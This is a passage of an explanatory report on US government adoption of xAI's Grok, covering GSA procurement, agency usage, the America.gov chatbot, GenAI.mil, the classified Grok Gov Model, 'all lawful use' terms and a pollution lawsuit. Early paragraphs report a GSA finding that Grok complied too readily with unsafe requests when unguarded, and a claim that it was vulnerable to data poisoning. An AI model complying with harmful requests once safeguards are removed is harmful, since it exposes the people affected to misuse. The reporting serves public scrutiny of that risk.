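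*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (The Wall Street Journal, 27 February 2026) gave a less favourable account. A GSA team studying AI had told senior officials in a report that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that it complied with requests too readily without added safeguards. Largely for safety reasons, GSA had kept Grok off USAi, its site where federal staff can try out different models. GSA officials were told to add xAI's logo anyway, so it appeared on the site even though Grok was not available there.

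Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official who had pushed for Grok's return to the schedule, replied that the agency had "followed established procedures" and would keep Grok on sale. His reply does not contradict the report. Neither do xAI's figures, because xAI measured Grok with its safeguards on, while the GSA team was describing what happened without them. This difference matters most to an agency that builds its own application through the API, because it may write its own system prompt and would need to check that the protections still work.

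The Journal's sources also said Grok was unusually vulnerable to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on, but they gave no figures. They described a classified review by the National Security Agency that found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with Claude. The review took place in November 2024, eight months before Grok 4 came out, so it is weak evidence about the product agencies could buy.

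xAI has since reported doing more to build refusals into the model itself. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, it described training the model on examples that reason through the refusal policy, and then on a mixture of harmless and harmful requests. In principle this addresses the weakness that GSA's team found, since a trained habit does not disappear when a customer changes the system prompt.

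### Who used it

Federal agencies list their uses of AI in inventories that OMB collects. Reuters went through the 2025 records and found more than 400 entries that named a supplier:

| Supplier | Entries |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, including through Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
| Google and other Alphabet products | 33 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
| xAI | 3 |

The three xAI entries were limited tests or pilots at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and at the Election Assistance Commission, a small agency that helps states run elections. FedScoop reported that an Energy Department laboratory, presumably Livermore, was trying Grok for general research and writing documents. The commission told Reuters that its evaluation was "ongoing".

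Reuters also found Grok in use at the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), for tasks such as writing first drafts and posting on social media. Reuters seems to have left these out of its count of three, which came from the part of the inventory on more ambitious uses. OPM said its staff mostly used Copilot. FedScoop also names the Treasury as a user but gives no details.

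The inventories probably understate Grok's use, since many entries name no supplier and the records cover a year in which the 42-cent deal was available for only three months. But these limitations affect every supplier, and the omissions would have to be very uneven to close a gap of 234 to 3. Even USDA, which sponsored xAI's FedRAMP application, may not have used Grok much. The department said it was "proud to sponsor Grok", but three of its IT staff told Reuters they did not know of anyone there using it.

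Distrust of Grok in government and its lack of FedRAMP approval are plausible reasons for its low use by agencies, but they can't be the only ones, because companies were not using it much either. Netskope, which monitors its corporate customers' web traffic, told Reuters that 2 in every 1,000 users were using Grok, down from a peak of 5.

Grok's most public civilian role began on 29 September 2026, when the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers the public's questions from about 29,000 government websites. GSA runs it, and Grok and Google's Gemini power it, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. The White House's own design team built the site, so it is not an example of the custom applications xAI had offered to build.

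On its first day, the chatbot told the Associated Press that official sources showed no fraud widespread enough to change the result of the 2020 election, contradicting Trump. It is unclear which of the two models wrote that answer. Within hours, the chatbot was refusing "political questions". For now the site only answers questions and links to official pages, but the government plans to let people use it to apply for services such as passports and Medicare in 2027.

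## The defence versions: GenAI.mil, custom models and classified networks

xAI has supplied the military with two products, which press reports often treat as one. The first is an assistant for unclassified office work. Staff open it on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's internal site for commercial AI assistants. The second is a custom version of Grok for classified networks, which the department calls the Grok Gov Model and uses in its targeting software, among other systems. xAI agreed to supply both after it had won the prototype contract of July 2025.

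### Grok on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with one assistant, Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to log in immediately and to use AI "every single day", according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. On 22 December the Department of War signed an agreement to add Grok. Its announcement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, set a target of "early 2026", with access for all military and civilian personnel. Grok would run at Impact Level 5 (IL5), so staff could use it with sensitive but unclassified material, such as personnel records and contract details.

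Hegseth soon set a tighter deadline. In January 2026, he announced at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas that Grok would "go live later this month" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). It went live under the name Starshield AI on 31 August, seven months late.

In its launch release, the department gave no reason for the delay. ChatGPT joined the site on the same day as Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had promised both in December, along with Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI had far more experience with government customers than xAI but waited just as long, which suggests a shared cause, such as the accreditation process or the site itself. Grok's own troubles may also have played a part.

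In February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* listed Grok among the models already available on the military's unclassified systems. That may refer to a system other than GenAI.mil, because Gemini was the only assistant on GenAI.mil until August.

According to the Department of War, the August version had "deep-thinking inference", which lets the model spend longer on a question before answering, and three modes called Auto, Fast and Expert. Staff could also set up their own workspaces, continue projects across sessions, and save "playbooks" so that colleagues could reuse a way of doing a task. The department suggested that purchasing staff might use Grok for market research and that logisticians might use it to manage supply chains. It offered free training, live and on demand.

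ChatGPT's military version had similar features: chat, files, projects and custom assistants. The announcements gave staff little basis for choosing between the two. The department presented having a choice as the benefit, since it wanted to avoid depending on one supplier.

The department also reported that more than 1.7 million people had joined GenAI.mil in its first nine months. They joined while Gemini was the only assistant there, so the figure doesn't measure Grok's audience. It also counts everyone who has ever joined, not just regular users. The department has given no comparable figure for Grok.

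### The live data from X

Grok's promised access to X would have set it apart, because Google and OpenAI did not own a social network and could not easily have matched it. In December the department had told staff to expect "real‑time global insights from the X platform", which it called "a decisive information advantage". xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) described this access as "unique" to its government users in the department.

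In August the department did not mention X in its release or in its news service's story about the launch. It remains unconfirmed whether military users got the feed. It would be odd for the department to leave out a feature it had called decisive, so xAI may well have launched without it.

There are two plausible reasons to hold it back. When someone searches X from inside a protected system, the search can reveal what they are working on, unless the supplier copies the posts into the system first. A foreign government can also post false material on X very cheaply, in the hope that an American officer's AI assistant will pick it up. The department has given neither as its reason.

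### The classified agreement and "all lawful use"

xAI's December statement contained a second promise, which had nothing to do with GenAI.mil. The company would provide "a family of government-optimized foundation models" for classified operations. A foundation model is the large general-purpose model on which a developer builds particular products. xAI set no date and did not explain how it would optimise the models.

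On 23 February 2026 a defence official confirmed to Axios that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems. Until then, Claude had been the only model available there, but the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic and might need a replacement. According to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, officials considered Grok less cutting-edge and less reliable than Claude and expected the switch to be difficult.

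xAI had accepted the Pentagon's condition of "all lawful use". AI companies usually attach usage policies to their products that forbid some things the law allows. Under this standard the supplier gives up that power, and the department may use the model for anything legal, including intelligence analysis, weapons development and operations on the battlefield.

Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. The Pentagon insisted on access for any purpose its leaders considered lawful. Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* quotes a post in which Hegseth wrote that troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in August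 a federal judge ruled that the department's actions against the company were "illegal and baseless".

The standard is only as restrictive as the law, and the law sets few limits on either of Anthropic's points. Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main restraint is the department's own directive, which requires weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can change that directive, and Warren asked whether it planned to.

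On surveillance, she noted that the department regularly acquires very large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. If it can lawfully hold the data, "all lawful use" probably lets it search them with Grok, which would be much faster than using analysts. Supporters of the standard can reasonably reply that Congress and the courts should set such limits, and that a software supplier has no mandate to, but this principle offers little protection where Congress has not acted. In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill to let only human operators make decisions that could kill people.

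xAI's willingness to sign gave it only a short lead. OpenAI had agreed terms of its own by 28 February, five days after the news of xAI's deal. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX (by then xAI's owner), OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which handle classified information. These agreements allowed "lawful operational use".

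The department did not publish the contracts. Warren asked for the full text of all eight and asked how xAI's February terms differed from those of May. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether any company negotiated exceptions, or whether "lawful operational use" is narrower than "all lawful use" or means the same thing.

### What the Pentagon told a court in Mississippi

The most detailed public account of the classified model comes from a pollution case. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis. The NAACP alleged that xAI had installed 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025 and run them without a permit (Wright, 2026, *Citizen Suit Enforcement/Clean Air Act*). Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*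 reports that there were 57 by June 2026. xAI maintains that the turbines are mobile and temporary, and Mississippi requires no air permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year.

In May the NAACP asked the judge to stop xAI from running the turbines while the case went on. On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the suit threatened national security. It supported the request with a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, the Pentagon office that had awarded xAI's 2025 contract.

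Stanley wrote that the military relied on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, known as the Grok Gov Model, for missions that included targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. In a passage quoted in *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026), he wrote that the model also supported military planning, wrote and condensed reports, and predicted forces' supply and maintenance needs. It also analysed enemy positions from the enemy's point of view and helped manage personnel and medical supply lines.

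Stanley's best-known claim was about Operation Epic Fury, the US war against Iran that began in late February 2026. He wrote that US forces had used over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That is about 21 targets an hour. He credited the Grok Gov Model with "greatly increased operational efficiency".

The Debrief (2026) quotes the full sentence, whose subject is "MSS frontier workflows". MSS is the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to spot threats in drone video automatically, and it now gives more than 50,000 users a shared picture of a conflict. Stanley credited Maven with enabling the strikes and Grok with making the work more efficient. In Fields' shortened version, Grok itself "enabled" the strikes. The Debrief's own article goes further and describes Grok as having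 fired the missiles, which nothing in the quoted statement supports.

Stanley's published remarks are consistent with Grok having had either a large or a small role in the work. Before a strike, people and software have to find an object, work out what it is, decide whether to attack it, choose a weapon and get approval. A language model that summarises intelligence reports for an analyst speeds up this process without choosing anything. One that ranks possible targets has much more influence, even if an officer approves each attack.

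The timing raises a further doubt. Claw Times, summarising a TechCrunch report of 16 March, quotes the department as describing Grok as "onboarded" to classified systems but "not yet being used" there. Maven had first run on Claude, and the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war, according to an AFP report in Arab News. Stanley's sentence does not date the 96 hours. His claim conflicts with what the department was telling reporters at the time only if those hours fell in the opening weeks of the war.

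Stanley had told Congress about the same war a month earlier, in May. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) credited Maven and the department's War Data Platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets, and did not mention Grok. The omission is weaker evidence against Grok's importance because he did not name any other company's model either. But the statement shows that he could explain the military's speed without mentioning xAI when the company's power supply was not at stake.

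Stanley's figures measure how many targets US forces attacked and how fast. The quoted passages contain no error rate and no comparison with Claude or with analysts working without a language model. Common Dreams pointed out that he identified none of the targets. In March more than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth whether AI had helped select an Iranian girls' school that US forces bombed on the first day of the war, killing more than 150 people. No public evidence links Grok to that strike, and if the department's March account was right, Grok cannot have been involved.

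### Three models or four

Press accounts disagree about how exclusive Grok's position is. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* describes Grok as one of four models supporting critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, but this merges two separate claims. The Debrief quotes Stanley as saying that four models are "capable of supporting national security applications" and that three providers are equipped for critical operations on those networks. Kanu (2026), in *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*, found the same two numbers in the Justice Department's court papers.

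Three companies were therefore "equipped" to support work on the classified networks, though the number of models in daily use may differ. Stanley attributed the short list to "the enormous resources required for initial certification". That would explain why the department did not want to lose a supplier. By then the department also had agreements with eight companies, some of which mainly sell chips or cloud services.

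### Power for the data centre

Stanley made his statement to persuade a judge that shutting down the turbines would hurt the military. He was under oath, so he had good reason not to invent facts, but he had no reason to dwell on Grok's weaknesses.

Stanley's argument was mostly about the future. A classified model runs inside its own network, so it would not necessarily stop if the turbines in Mississippi did. He warned that the military's tools would be "severely impacted" if shortages of energy or computing power kept xAI from deploying, refining and upgrading the model. This is plausible because, according to The Decoder, xAI has only one other major data centre. However, he gave no figure in the quoted passages for how much of Colossus 2's capacity went to military work, and most of Grok's users are consumers and companies.

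The NAACP replied that the Clean Air Act has no national security exemption for claims like its own (NAACP, *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI*, 2026). In October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit by itself (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, again asking the court to recognise that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). xAI's request for dismissal also failed, so the case is going ahead (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

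### How the custom model differs and who tested it

Stanley's word "derivatives" is the best public clue to what the Grok Gov Model is. It rules out a model that xAI built from scratch for the military, but leaves unclear whether xAI trained a commercial Grok further on military material or mostly gave it new instructions and connections to other software. Stanley also wrote of "tailored functionality" and features "found in no other frontier AI model", but in the published passages he did not name those features or the commercial version from which xAI derived the model.

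The model is derived from commercial Grok and probably shares many of its strengths and faults, so the tests that xAI and GSA ran on Grok 4 are partly relevant. They are a poor guide to its safeguards, though, because xAI's commercial figures measure how reliably Grok refuses to help with violence and other crimes, while a model that helps with targeting has to answer questions about how to attack things. xAI must have adjusted those refusals or used a narrower set, and it has not published the new rules.

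The department must have certified the model's security before putting it on classified networks. But that certification, like FedRAMP's, would not show how often Grok misreads an intelligence report or invents a detail, which an officer planning a strike would most want to know.

In her March 2026 letter, Warren cited reports that the department's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and then stepped down, partly because he felt that safety had become "an afterthought" in the push to expand AI. She asked whether the department had put Grok through the usual test and evaluation process for military purchases, and what would keep the model from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions.

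Hegseth's January speech gives some reason to take the first question seriously. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where barriers to AI had become "operational risks", and promised that "we are blowing up these barriers". A new team had authority to waive any requirement not set by law. This doesn't prove that the department skipped any tests of Grok, and it could have run thorough ones and classified the results. But in July, after the department had credited Grok with a role in attacks on 2,000 targets, Warren was still asking what testing the department did to compare the accuracy of different companies' models.
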